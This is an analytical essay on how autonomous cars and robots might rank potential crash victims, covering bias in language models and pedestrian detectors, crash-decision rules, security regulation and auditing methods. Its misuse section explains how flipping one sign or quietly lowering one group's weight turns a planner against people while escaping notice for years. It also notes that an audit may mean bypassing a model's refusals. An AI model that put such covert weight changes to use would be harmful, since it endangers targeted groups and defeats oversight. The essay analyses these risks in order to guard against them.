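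The rules can also rank people by accident. One rule, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to attack humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A person may sometimes injure an attacker to save her own life, but a robot that followed this rule would put a machine's survival above a human's safety. Sermanet and colleagues recognise that science fiction biases the rules towards conflict, and intend the constitutions only for research. The example still shows that a rule can rank people without looking like a ranking, which is why somebody should check whom generated rules could harm.

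### Equal worth, or no answer?

A developer that finds its model gives some lives more weight than others could train it to weight all lives equally or to decline to choose between them.

One advantage of an equal-worth rule is that others can test it. Between two groups of the same size, the model should choose each about half the time, and the exchange rate should be one to one. The rule also still applies when the model has to act. But the tests would have to include realistic tasks and hints, because a model can look neutral on a bare question and still be easier to push towards one group. Training could also overshoot. Blandfort and colleagues found that when hints backfired, models often reasoned about fairness or discrimination and then overcorrected towards the other group. And equal worth doesn't settle whether five people should always come before one, since Taurek thought equal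 concern required a coin toss.

When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as instructions before the dilemmas, the model's choices often matched the ranking less well. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six. A short rule about equal worth may therefore work better than a long list, although neither experiment tested training or a rule about people.

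Declining works well in ordinary conversation, where someone who asks a chatbot whether an American or a Nigerian should live usually loses nothing if it won't choose. But a model that declined too readily would fail people with good reasons to compare lives, such as a health official who wants to know which of two malaria programmes prevents more deaths. And a model that sorts emergency calls has to put them in some order.

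Developers can combine the two, so that a model declines questions nobody needs answered and gives lives equal weight when its output affects who gets help or gets hurt. If a developer had to choose one, I think equal worth would be better. A model trained only to decline would no longer give the answers that researchers use to detect an unequal ranking, but the ranking could still affect which patients it puts first or which charities it recommends.

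## What new misuse and failures does the ability to rank victims create?

Anyone who can edit how a machine compares outcomes for different people can turn that machine against some of them. Vanderelst and Winfield tested how little editing this takes, using two Nao robots, humanoid machines about 60 cm tall. Their set-up imitated a shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. A red robot stood in for the human player, and a blue robot was her assistant. Two spots on the floor of a small arena served as buttons, one right and one wrong in each trial. The assistant's software received the answer, but the player had no information and walked towards whichever button the researchers had picked.

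About once a second, the software compared five actions. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or stay where it was and point to either button. The software inferred the player's destination from the direction of her walk, on the assumption that she would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then predicted where each robot would end up, and scored that position by its distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

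$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores over 0.99. One line of code then used the player's score, *q*ₕ, or the assistant's own score, *q*ᵣ, to give each action a single value. By changing that line, Vanderelst and Winfield got three different assistants:

| Version | Value of an action | If the player heads for the right button | If she heads for the wrong button |
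|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | *q*ₕ | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competing | *q*ᵣ | Goes to the right button and blocks her | Goes to the right button |
| Harming | −*q*ₕ | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Suppose the buttons are a metre apart and the player is walking towards the correct one. Her score is over 0.99 if the assistant does nothing and 0.08 if it points to the wrong button, so the helping version does nothing. The minus sign turns these scores into less than −0.99 and −0.08. The second is now higher, so the harming version points her to the wrong button. It gains nothing from this and never goes to the correct button itself. All three versions use the same tracking and predictions.

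In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield favoured building ethical robots, with legislation to prevent misuse. But in the 2018 version of their paper, they seriously doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but now feared that unscrupulous people would compromise the robots' rules even under strong governance. In his part of Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, he argued that a robot's ethical rules take up only a few lines of code, which makes those lines "a single point of vulnerability".

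Two of Winfield's co-authors were less worried about misuse. Erica Neely pointed out that people can misuse almost anything, and that nobody insists on making all objects light because someone might drop a heavy one out of a window. Adam Poulsen thought possible deliberate misuse was a poor reason to stop research. Winfield can accept both points, because he claims only that a robot with an explicit ethical rule is easier to turn into a weapon than the same robot without one.

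### What a ranking adds

A driverless car with no ethical rule still has to predict collisions in order to avoid them. If someone reversed the sign of the collision penalty in an ordinary planner, the car would seek collisions. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that hackers can attack cars without explicit ethics, but they think it is far harder to turn these cars into weapons, because no small set of rules controls their behaviour. That may be true of a car that runs on one large trained network, but in a planner with a cost function, a handful of weights already control how the car treats danger. So if the robot experiment were enough reason to reject harm-ranking policies, it would also be a reason to reject collision avoidance.

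A ranking by personal traits does add new dangers, though. The car needs a detector for each trait, and once engineers have installed one, other software can use its output. The car would probably also have to keep records, because an investigator who wanted to know why it had spared one person and hit another would need its estimates of their ages or disabilities. To have these ready for any crash, the car would have to estimate the traits of everyone it passed and store at least some of the estimates with the time and place. Police forces, advertisers and stalkers could use those records.

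The ranking also gives an attacker a *selector*, a place in the software where a group of people has its own weight. He could change that weight to endanger one group while leaving everyone else as safe as before. If the car ignored traits, he could only attack indiscriminately. Reversing its collision penalty would endanger his own friends too, and everyone would soon notice. Patrick Lin's comparison of cars that rank victims to targeting weapons fits this use of a ranking, though it doesn't fit most rankings.

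A small change to a selector could also escape notice for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's driverless cars would normally injure 100 members of a minority each year, and that someone lowers the group's weight just enough to add five more. Chance makes that count vary by about 10 from year to year. Investigators who looked only at the totals would need about 16 years of data before the excess was twice the chance variation.

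A number-based rule adds almost none of this risk. The car already has to detect people to avoid them, and counting them requires no information about who they are. An attacker who reversed the rule could send cars towards crowds, but he could do much the same by reversing the collision penalty in a planner that adds up everyone's risk. The potential for misuse is therefore a strong argument against trait-based rankings but only a weak one against counting.

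### Adjustable settings, paid priority and official orders

Besides hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield worry about settings that users or support engineers can adjust, because someone might move a robot outside its "ethical envelope" by mistake or on purpose. They propose having no such settings. Car owners who had one would always be tempted to put passengers first.

They also worry that a manufacturer could build unethical behaviour into its own robots for profit, and mention Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal of 2015. They conclude that no technical measure can prevent this. The fear of exposure is the main deterrent, and ethical standards for robot design may help.

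A company could profit from ranking by selling priority. The European Commission's rules prevent it from selling priority to passengers, because the car may not rank the lives of people outside it below those of people inside. But a company could sell pedestrians a subscription, and its cars could recognise subscribers by their phones and protect them ahead of other pedestrians. Everyone affected would be outside the car, so that clause would not apply. The ban on weighting people by "personal characteristics" would apply only if being a customer counts as one. A carmaker whose cars spared other cars of the same brand could make a similar defence. Neither scheme would be fairer than selling priority to passengers.

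A government could also misuse a ranking, for example by ordering cars to protect its officials first or to take less care around an unpopular minority. If the cars already recognised uniforms or religious dress, and the planner already had a weight for each group, the government would need only to demand new weights. Changing priorities can be very easy: the triage models that Hu and colleagues tested did so on a written instruction, without retraining. A company that had never built detectors for such clothing could truthfully say its cars couldn't comply. The government could still order the company to build them, but that would take months and involve many engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist.

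Vanderelst and Winfield consider encrypting the robot's rules, or making the robot check them with a secure server and switch them off if the check fails. They expect neither defence to deter the most determined hackers, who might steal the keys. Switching off the rules is safe for a robot in a shell game, but a moving car would still have to steer somewhere, and its remaining weights would determine who got hurt. Both defences are also useless against a manufacturer or government that legitimately holds the keys.

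### Helmets and disguises

Some failures happen without an attacker, when people adapt to a rule or when the rule penalises people for being careful. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, at the same speed either way, and the crash would have a 10% chance of killing the one without a helmet and a 6% chance of killing the one with a helmet. A car that minimises expected deaths would hit the cyclist with the helmet, so she would be hit because she took a precaution that the other cyclist didn't.

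This is unlikely to discourage anyone from wearing a helmet. With these numbers, the helmet still makes its wearer safer unless the rule raises her chance of a collision by more than two-thirds, and cars choose between two cyclists far too rarely to raise it that much. Her complaint is that the rule unfairly makes her bear the harm because she took care to avoid it.

A car that ignored helmets and chose at random would kill 0.08 people on average in this situation, compared with 0.06 under the rule that minimises deaths. Ignoring helmets would therefore cause about one extra death in every 50 such choices, which seems acceptable to avoid penalising people who take precautions. A car that rewarded caution by always hitting the cyclist without a helmet would kill 0.10 people on average.

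EU law doesn't clearly settle whether a car may be programmed to hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without. A helmet is hardly a personal characteristic, and the recommendation to take account of vulnerability could even support sparing the cyclist without one. If vulnerability depends only on whether someone is inside a vehicle, the two cyclists are equally vulnerable and the problem disappears. The Munich planner's harm formula has no term for helmets, so it would treat the two cyclists alike.

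People can also exploit a rule by changing how they look. Winfield calls this gaming, meaning tricking a robot into misbehaving. If cars spared people with pushchairs, some people might push an empty one. Hardly anyone would do this just to prepare for an unlikely crash, but people would have a better reason if cars also stopped sooner or left more room for pushchairs, because the disguise would then help them every day. As more people used it, a pushchair would become weaker evidence of a baby, and the families the rule was meant to protect would lose some of their priority.

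### When most of the flags are wrong

A trait detector can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children, and a detector correctly flags 95% of the children but also flags 10% of the adults. Among 2,000 pedestrians, the results would be:

| | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a child | 95 | 190 | 285 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 1,710 | 1,715 |
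| All pedestrians | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only a third of the people flagged as children are children. The same answer follows from Bayes' theorem, which combines the detector's accuracy with how common children are:

$$P(\text{child}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.95\times 0.05}{0.95\times 0.05 + 0.10\times 0.95} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Most of the detector's flags for children are wrong, even though it catches nearly every child, because there are 19 times as many adults and it mistakes a modest share of them for children. The problem is worse for rarer traits. If one pedestrian in a hundred were pregnant, a detector with the same error rates would be right for only 9% of the people it flagged. Flags for children would be right about 90% of the time outside a school where half of the pedestrians are children. Children may also make up a larger share of people who run into the road than of pedestrians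 in general, which would make the flags more reliable in emergencies.

In a choice between one flagged person and one unflagged person, the detector's errors would seldom lead the car to kill a child to save an adult. That would require the flagged person to be an adult and the unflagged person to be one of the few children the detector missed. If the car met such pairs at random, this would happen about once in 500 choices. In about two-thirds of the choices, both people would be adults, and the car would spare one for being short or wearing a school-style rucksack.

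The errors become much more costly if the rule lets a child outweigh a larger number of adults. Suppose the car must kill either one flagged person or two unflagged people, and its rule is to spare anyone flagged as a child. About two times in three, it kills two people to save one adult. A better rule would take account of the detector's uncertainty. If a child counts as much as three adults, a flagged person counts on average as:

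$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx 1.67$$

That is less than two, so the car should spare the two unflagged people. With this detector, the car should spare one flagged person over two others only if a child counts as more than four adults. Very few people who want to protect children would defend that ratio, yet a simple rule to spare anyone flagged as a child would also save the one flagged person over the two others.

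Cars with the same software also make the same mistakes. One human driver may mistake a tall eleven-year-old for an adult, but the next may not. If a detector relies on height, every car in the fleet will deny that child the priority given to children, and will give it to short adults. Engineers can correct a whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do with millions of human drivers, but a faulty update can spread just as fast.

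### Whom do detectors miss?

Before a car can classify a child, it has to detect that somebody is there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States, in which they had labelled people's age and sex by hand. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight missed children significantly more often. The average and three of the detectors show that a small gap can accompany very poor performance:

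| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

Of the eight detectors, CSP had the smallest gap in miss rates between children and adults, but it missed half of the children. Faster RCNN missed children five times as often as adults, but it missed only about half as many children as CSP did. A regulator who required the smallest gap would have picked CSP, which was worse than Faster RCNN for both children and adults. A fairness test for detectors therefore needs a limit on how many people they miss in each group.

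Li and colleagues think children's size is a likely cause, because small figures occupy few pixels and give the detectors less information. Darkness made the problem worse. At night, the detectors missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

The evidence on skin tone is more mixed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) raised the question of whether detectors used in driving research find people of all skin tones equally well. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in poor light. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, with detectors missing 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people. Three of the detectors missed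 light-skinned people significantly more often, and none missed dark-skinned people significantly more often. So far, there is much stronger evidence that detectors miss children than that they consistently miss people with dark skin.

Some detection gaps are unrelated to the traits people usually discuss. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who were side-on to the camera. Missing side-on pedestrians is particularly dangerous because people usually appear side-on when they cross in front of a car. Hiding someone's hips, legs or ankles also hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. Parked cars hide those lower parts when a person steps out between them.

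These studies tested how well a detector finds people in single images. A driverless car takes many images a second and may also have radar and laser sensors, so a person missed in one image may be detected in the next. Waymo's record with pedestrians suggests that complete systems do far better than these detectors would alone. But a delay of a few images leaves less distance for braking. Whether a rule gives children priority or ignores age, it can't help a child the car hasn't detected yet, and it doesn't make the car detect her any sooner.

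### Are hidden rankings any safer?

A defender of written rankings can reply that people can also abuse hidden rankings, and that nobody can find that abuse by reading a line of code. Researchers can test this reply because some now use language models to make driving decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, collected 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes with a pedestrian about to cross. They asked four models whether the car should stop, then repeated each scene with a personal detail added, such as the pedestrian's sex, religion or disability.

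No one had told the models to rank pedestrians, but adding details about a pedestrian changed their answers. Qwen-3, a small model that could run inside a car, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description didn't mention sex and for 61% when it called the pedestrian female. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. All four models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. GPT-4o stopped nearly every time. Most of its differences between groups were too small to be significant, but it stopped about half a percentage point less often for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs than for Jews.

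Yoldas and colleagues also showed street images to models that can process pictures, using only images where the model had judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and needed the car to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it classed as having fair white skin and none it classed as having very dark skin. These figures are better evidence of incompetence than of bias, since a car that stops for only 7% of the people it judges need it to stop is unsafe for pedestrians of any skin tone. The groups also depended on the model's guesses about skin tone, and the scenes differed in other ways. The written test is stronger evidence because only the personal detail changed.

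Human drivers have similar biases. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians because drivers were less likely to stop for them. A driving model that learns from human behaviour might copy this bias. Someone who wanted to harm a group could also choose training examples from drivers who endangered it, and could later claim that the bias was an accident because inspectors would find no weight in the model labelled with the group's name.

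Winfield's "single point of vulnerability" can also make a car's ethical rule easier to inspect. If the rule takes up a few lines, an inspector can read them and check that every car still runs the approved version. By contrast, Yoldas and colleagues had to create 44,198 versions of their scenes to look for disability bias alone. Their tests covered only the disabilities they had thought of, and only answers to written questions.

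A car isn't safe from abuse just because nobody wrote a ranking. But that doesn't justify giving cars trait detectors, because engineers can write a short, checkable rule that uses no traits. On average, the models that Yoldas and colleagues tested stopped more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's traits, though Mistral stopped less often when the description left out the pedestrian's sex.

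Keeping traits away from the part of a system that makes decisions takes some work. The model that Yoldas and colleagues used to turn images into text mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked to. If one model in a car describes the scene and another decides what to do, that detail would reach the second model unless a filter removed it. Filtering words is fairly easy, but a model that decides directly from images can still respond to clothes, hair and skin.

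Auditors, however, do need information about traits. GPT-4o refused to guess the traits of people in images, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of their image test. They note that an audit may require bypassing such protections. It is less risky for auditors to supply the trait labels themselves, as Li and colleagues did with their street images. The information then stays in the test laboratory, and the car needs no trait detector.

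### What security rules require

Existing rules treat tampering mainly as a matter of computer security. Under the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must protect the driving system from unauthorised access and show that their process for updating software works. Each car or its maker must also identify the approved software version, which would help an inspector notice an unapproved change. Data stored in the car must be protected against manipulation, for instance through an anti-tampering design.

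*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out detailed rules on unauthorised access to vehicles. A manufacturer must identify a vehicle's critical parts, assess the threats to them exhaustively, manage risks from suppliers and test its protections before approval. The approval authority must then test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, and must refuse approval if the assessment, protection or testing falls short. Monitoring must continue once the cars are on the road, and the cars must record data that helps experts analyse attacks. The certificate for a manufacturer's security system lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

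A few lines of code that determine who gets hurt would surely count as a critical part. But the regulation covers attacks on vehicles, so it offers little protection against a manufacturer that sells priority or obeys an improper government order. The separate ban on weighting personal characteristics has to cover those cases, and a manufacturer selling subscriptions to pedestrians would exploit its gaps. The regulation also doesn't address a detector that misses children when no one has tampered with it.

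The new UN regulation on driverless systems could help with some of these failures. UN News reports that auditors must check how a manufacturer manages safety throughout a system's life, and that manufacturers must show their virtual tests are credible. But session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the draft as relying more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer could use that flexibility to investigate how well its detectors recognize children or how someone might misuse its planner, but it could also give these questions very little attention unless the auditors insisted.

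Officials are still working on the security rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was reviewing amendments to Regulation No. 155 in September 2026 for vehicles that different companies build in stages, which matters if one company makes the car and another adds the driving software. In a May document, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked what happens to the safety of vehicles when their manufacturer shuts down and can no longer maintain them. Such cars could stay on the road for years with a known weakness in the code that decides whom they hit, and no company left to repair it.

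## If ranking is forbidden, what should the machine do instead?

A machine with no rule for choosing between people can end up helping none of them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) demonstrated this with small wheeled robots. The rescuer had to cross an arena containing a 60 cm square "hole" that existed only in software. Other robots, standing in for people, couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

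Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated how much danger each would leave everyone in. If its choice made no difference to the person, A did whatever was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action that left the person in the least danger, even at the risk of a collision. When there was one person to save, A drove into the path of the robot playing that person and turned it away from the hole every time.

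The researchers then added a second person, just as far from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, A saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that there was clearly time to save one. But A would start towards one, detect the other and turn round, until it was too late to save either. Its software kept no memory of its last decision, so it could reverse course every half second.

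A made 22 rescues out of a possible 66. If it had picked either robot and kept going, it would presumably have made at least 33, since it never failed when there was only one to save. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought people should choose that rule on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described a solution in *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots that face two equal harms choose at random and stick to their choice.

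In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović argues that driverless cars should have no pre-programmed rules for choosing one life over another. Robot A had no such rule, and its indecision led to more deaths than a coin toss would have. A car that can't avoid hitting someone still has to take some path, so if the law forbids ranking people, manufacturers need another way to choose that path.

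### Slowing down, or braking in the lane

The best rule for the opening case, with one person in the car's lane and two beside it, would prevent the case from arising. Suppose the person steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to start braking, then slows by 8 metres per second every second. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, it hits the person at about 29 km/h, but from 40 km/h it stops after about 13 metres without hitting anyone.

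Slowing down helps even when it doesn't prevent the crash. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death was more than twice as high at an impact speed of 50 km/h as at 40, and more than five times as high as at 30. Lower speed protects the person in the lane and the two beside it, so nobody has to choose between them. Suryana and colleagues make a similar point about UN guidelines that compare automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" human driver. They call the guidelines' situations, such as another car cutting in, ethically straightforward because everyone benefits when the vehicle responds well.

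Driving past 100 metres of parked vans at 40 km/h instead of 50 adds less than two seconds to the trip. But if someone steps out 5 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is already going about 21 km/h or slower. Few cities would accept that speed beside every parked van, so the car still needs a rule for the crashes that caution doesn't prevent.

One candidate is a fixed default, under which the car always brakes as hard as it can without leaving its lane. Davnall's argument for this depends on how tyres work. Braking and steering draw on the same limited grip, and because the two forces act at right angles, the braking that remains is:

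$$a_{brake} = \sqrt{a_{max}^2 - a_{steer}^2}$$

A car that uses 60% of its grip to steer has 80% left for braking. In the example, it would reach the person at about 34 km/h instead of 29, having moved only about 1.1 metres sideways, which might not be enough to miss someone in the middle of the lane. If the driving software brakes and steers harder than the tyres' grip allows, the tyres start to slide, which reduces their grip, and the car may spin. A car that brakes in a straight line is also easier for people nearby to predict than one that swerves.

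In the opening case, this car hits the one person. It would do the same if nobody were standing beside the lane, which is the rule's weak point. Davnall accepts this even on a flat, empty road, because the car can't rule out bumps or ditches in the verge. Her reasoning is strong for sharp swerves onto unknown ground, but much weaker when the person is at the edge of the lane and a slight turn onto clear tarmac would miss them.

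### What drivers already owe each other

The Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes and colleagues at Ford proposed a rule that allows such a movement. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, their project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law. They asked whether the policy applied to automated driving and when a car might ethically break a traffic rule.

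*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other road users. A car owes this duty to each person separately and may not breach its duty to one person to help another. The planner implements the duty by keeping a minimum distance from each road user, which depends on speed, road surface and the kind of road user.

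When a collision is imminent, the planner first looks for a trajectory that avoids the crash, keeps the minimum distance from everyone and obeys traffic law. If there isn't one, it may come closer than the minimum to the person it is about to hit, but not to anyone else. If that isn't enough, it may break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a double yellow line, provided it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state. If it still can't avoid the crash, it brakes and steers as hard as possible to reduce the impact, while keeping the minimum distance from everyone else.

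American law gives this approach some support. Courts accept a defence of *necessity* from people who broke a law to prevent a greater, imminent harm. In a reckless driving case about a trip to hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed into it.

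In the opening case, this car brakes and hits the one person, because steering aside would endanger two people who were not part of the emergency. If nobody were beside the lane, it would steer around the person. The planner never compares people, and a court could judge its decisions by the standards that already apply to human drivers.

But D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so under the rule the car would kill ten people in its lane rather than break one bystander's leg. The minimum distance makes this worse. If the minimum is one metre and the car could miss everybody only by passing half a metre from a cyclist, the planner would have to hit the person ahead, although passing the cyclist that closely would probably hurt nobody. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that too large a minimum distance could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, and they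 criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for this. That rival set of rules requires distances large enough to guarantee that cars never collide if everybody follows the rules.

They also claim support from Thomson's view that rights take priority over total benefit. But in the paper they cite, she allowed the bystander to turn the trolley, so her argument doesn't support an absolute ban on endangering someone new. The law of negligence, which requires drivers to act reasonably, may be a better foundation, though it seldom specifies what is reasonable when every option hurts someone.

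### Drawing lots, or minimising harm

The argument for a lottery is that it gives everyone a chance of being spared. In the opening case, the car would hit 1.5 people on average if a coin toss decided, compared with one if it stays in its lane. If the lottery were weighted by group size, the car would hit the one person two times in three, for an average of 1.33 people hit.

A car that uses a lottery must draw once and keep to the result. If it drew again in each of five planning cycles, it would hold the same course only one time in 16, and would otherwise dither like robot A. A lottery would also make the car swerve in some cases where braking straight would be safer for everyone nearby. Investigators couldn't tell from a single crash whether the draw was fair, so they would need a secure record of how the car generated the random number. Lotteries therefore seem best suited to breaking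 ties between manoeuvres that the car can carry out equally safely.

A car that minimises total harm while ignoring people's traits would estimate the injuries on each trajectory and choose the one with the lowest total. It would hit the one person in the opening case if all the injuries would be equally severe, and it would not kill ten people to spare one a broken leg. This is the only approach here that directly aims for the fewest deaths and injuries.

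Its weakness is that it relies on accurate predictions. Suppose the car estimates a 0.9 chance of killing the one person and a 0.5 chance of killing each of the two. The totals are 0.9 and 1.0 deaths, so it hits the one. If the real chance for each of the two was 0.4, it made the wrong choice. Davnall adds that a car sees a crowd from the side and may not be able to tell how many people are behind those in front. She also imagines schoolchildren who run into the road and then, when the car swerves, leap back into its new path. A planner could be set to swerve only when the predicted advantage is large, but someone would have to decide how large.

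### Letting the owner choose

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes leaving part of the decision to the passenger, who would set a dial to altruistic (putting other people first), impartial (minimising deaths) or egoistic (putting passengers first).

The dial makes no difference in the opening case, because no passenger is in danger. Contissa and colleagues think the car should then minimise deaths, so it hits the one person. If the car could also hit the wall on the far side of the street, killing its only passenger, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the one pedestrian. Each of these options kills one person, so the impartial car needs a preset preference or a random choice.

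The dial could also have a continuous range of settings. If the passenger's life has a weight of *x*, everyone else's has a weight of 1 − *x*, and the car multiplies each weight by the probability of death. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so the car swerves. But a passenger who valued their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk of their own death.

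The main argument for the dial is legal. Many courts excuse people who kill to save their own lives, but it is controversial whether that excuse covers a programmer who was never in danger. A passenger who set the dial might qualify. People might also accept driverless cars more readily if they could choose the setting.

These advantages don't outweigh the risk to pedestrians, who have no dial. Bracanović objects that an egoistic owner uses other people merely as a means of survival, without their consent. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, but that would only let richer owners pay to shift more risk onto pedestrians. An egoistic setting would also violate the EU's ban on ranking people outside the car below its passengers. Without that setting, owners could use the dial only to choose how much to sacrifice themselves. That choice is easier to defend,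 but probably few owners would want it.

### Does a default also pick victims?

Most of these approaches hit the same person in the opening case. They differ more when the people change places or when the space beside the lane is empty:

| Approach | One in lane, two beside | Two in lane, one beside | One in lane, nobody beside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down early | Nobody, if the car can stop | Nobody, if the car can stop | Nobody, if the car can stop |
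| Brake in lane | The one | The two | The one |
| Duty of care | The one | The two | Nobody |
| Coin toss | Either side | Either side | Nobody, as no draw is needed |
| Minimise harm, ignoring traits | The one | The one | Nobody |
| Owner's dial, passengers safe | The one | The one | Nobody |

Always braking in lane determines who gets hit as predictably as a ranking does, because the car hits whoever is in its lane. Engineers can know who is more likely to be hit before they sell any cars. If children made up 5% of pedestrians but 15% of the people who run in front of cars, to use invented numbers, their share of the victims would be three times their share of pedestrians.

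Contissa and colleagues think a human driver who stays on course and kills several people, instead of swerving and killing one, may have a legal justification, because the law condemns deliberate killing more than letting people die. They doubt that a programmer who makes staying on course the default can use this defence, since the programmer writes the instruction in advance whether the car goes straight or swerves.

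Still, braking in a straight line by default is less objectionable than ranking people by traits. It treats anyone in the same place the same way, and the reason for choosing it is that it reduces speed the most, regardless of whose life matters more. A ranking by age would give an old man less protection wherever he stood, while under the default his risk depends on where he happens to be standing.

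Lanes also let people predict where cars will go. The two people beside the lane could reasonably rely on the car to stay in it, so a car that steered into them would break an expectation that lets everyone share the street. This is a reason to prefer braking in the lane as the default over another manoeuvre an engineer might have picked. The argument is weaker in car parks and on shared streets without lanes. It also doesn't help small children who don't understand lane markings, and who are best protected by a car that slows down before they run out.

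The choice between the default and a number-based rule is closer. If five people are in the lane, one is beside it and the car can steer safely, staying in the lane kills four more people than swerving would. The fact that people rely on cars to stay in their lanes seems too weak a reason to accept those deaths. In practice, though, a car will seldom have reliable information about both the number of people at risk and its grip on the road.

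### Testing whether a car ignores traits

If the law requires a car to ignore traits such as age, an auditor can test whether it does. The auditor runs the driving software on a simulated scene in which the car must endanger someone, then changes one trait of one person and runs it again. The person's position, movement, size and clothing stay the same, as do the road, the weather and any random numbers the software uses. If changing only the person's apparent age changes the car's trajectory, age has affected the decision.

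The tests that Yoldas and colleagues ran on written street scenes used the same principle, but they asked models whether to stop instead of comparing trajectories. To measure the effect across *n* scenes, an auditor could use the risk *R* that the chosen trajectory puts on the person:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left[R_s(\text{old})-R_s(\text{young})\right]$$

A positive result means the car puts people at more risk when they look old. A result of zero does not prove that the car ignores age, because it could favour the old in half of the scenes and the young in the rest. The auditor should also look at individual scenes.

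If the auditor changes only a person's age in the list that the planner receives, a planner that ignores age should produce exactly the same trajectory. If the auditor edits camera images instead, even a fair system will show small differences, because any change to the pixels can slightly alter where the software locates a person. The auditor could measure these differences by changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of a jacket, and then check whether changing apparent age has a larger effect.

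The choice of test scenes matters as much as their number. Suppose a planner counts only 80% of an old person's risk. One trajectory puts a risk of 0.06 on a pedestrian, and the other puts a risk of 0.05 on someone else. If the pedestrian looks young, the planner takes the second trajectory. If the pedestrian looks old, the first trajectory scores only 0.048, and the planner takes it instead. But if the pedestrian's risk is 0.08, the discounted score is 0.064 and the planner takes the second trajectory either way, so an auditor who sees only the trajectories misses the discount. Audits should therefore include many scenes where the options are nearly tied, or give the auditor access to the scores as well as the trajectories.

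Body size and walking speed make the test harder, because there are good reasons for a car's software to use them. In two seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres and someone walking at 0.9 covers 1.8, which can decide whether they are still in front of the car. Size also affects how badly a crash hurts someone. But old people tend to walk more slowly, children are small, and women are on average smaller than men. If the auditor keeps size and speed fixed, the "child" in the test is an adult-sized figure with a child's face. If the auditor lets them vary, a different trajectory might reflect either those physical differences or favouritism.

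The auditor can separate these effects by changing the face and hair, then the height, then the walking speed, and finally all of them together. The results should match the manufacturer's published harm formula. In the Munich planner's formula, for example, a child's lower weight makes little difference. If a planner using this formula treated hitting a child as twice as bad as hitting an adult, weight couldn't explain the difference, and the manufacturer might be using size as a substitute for age.

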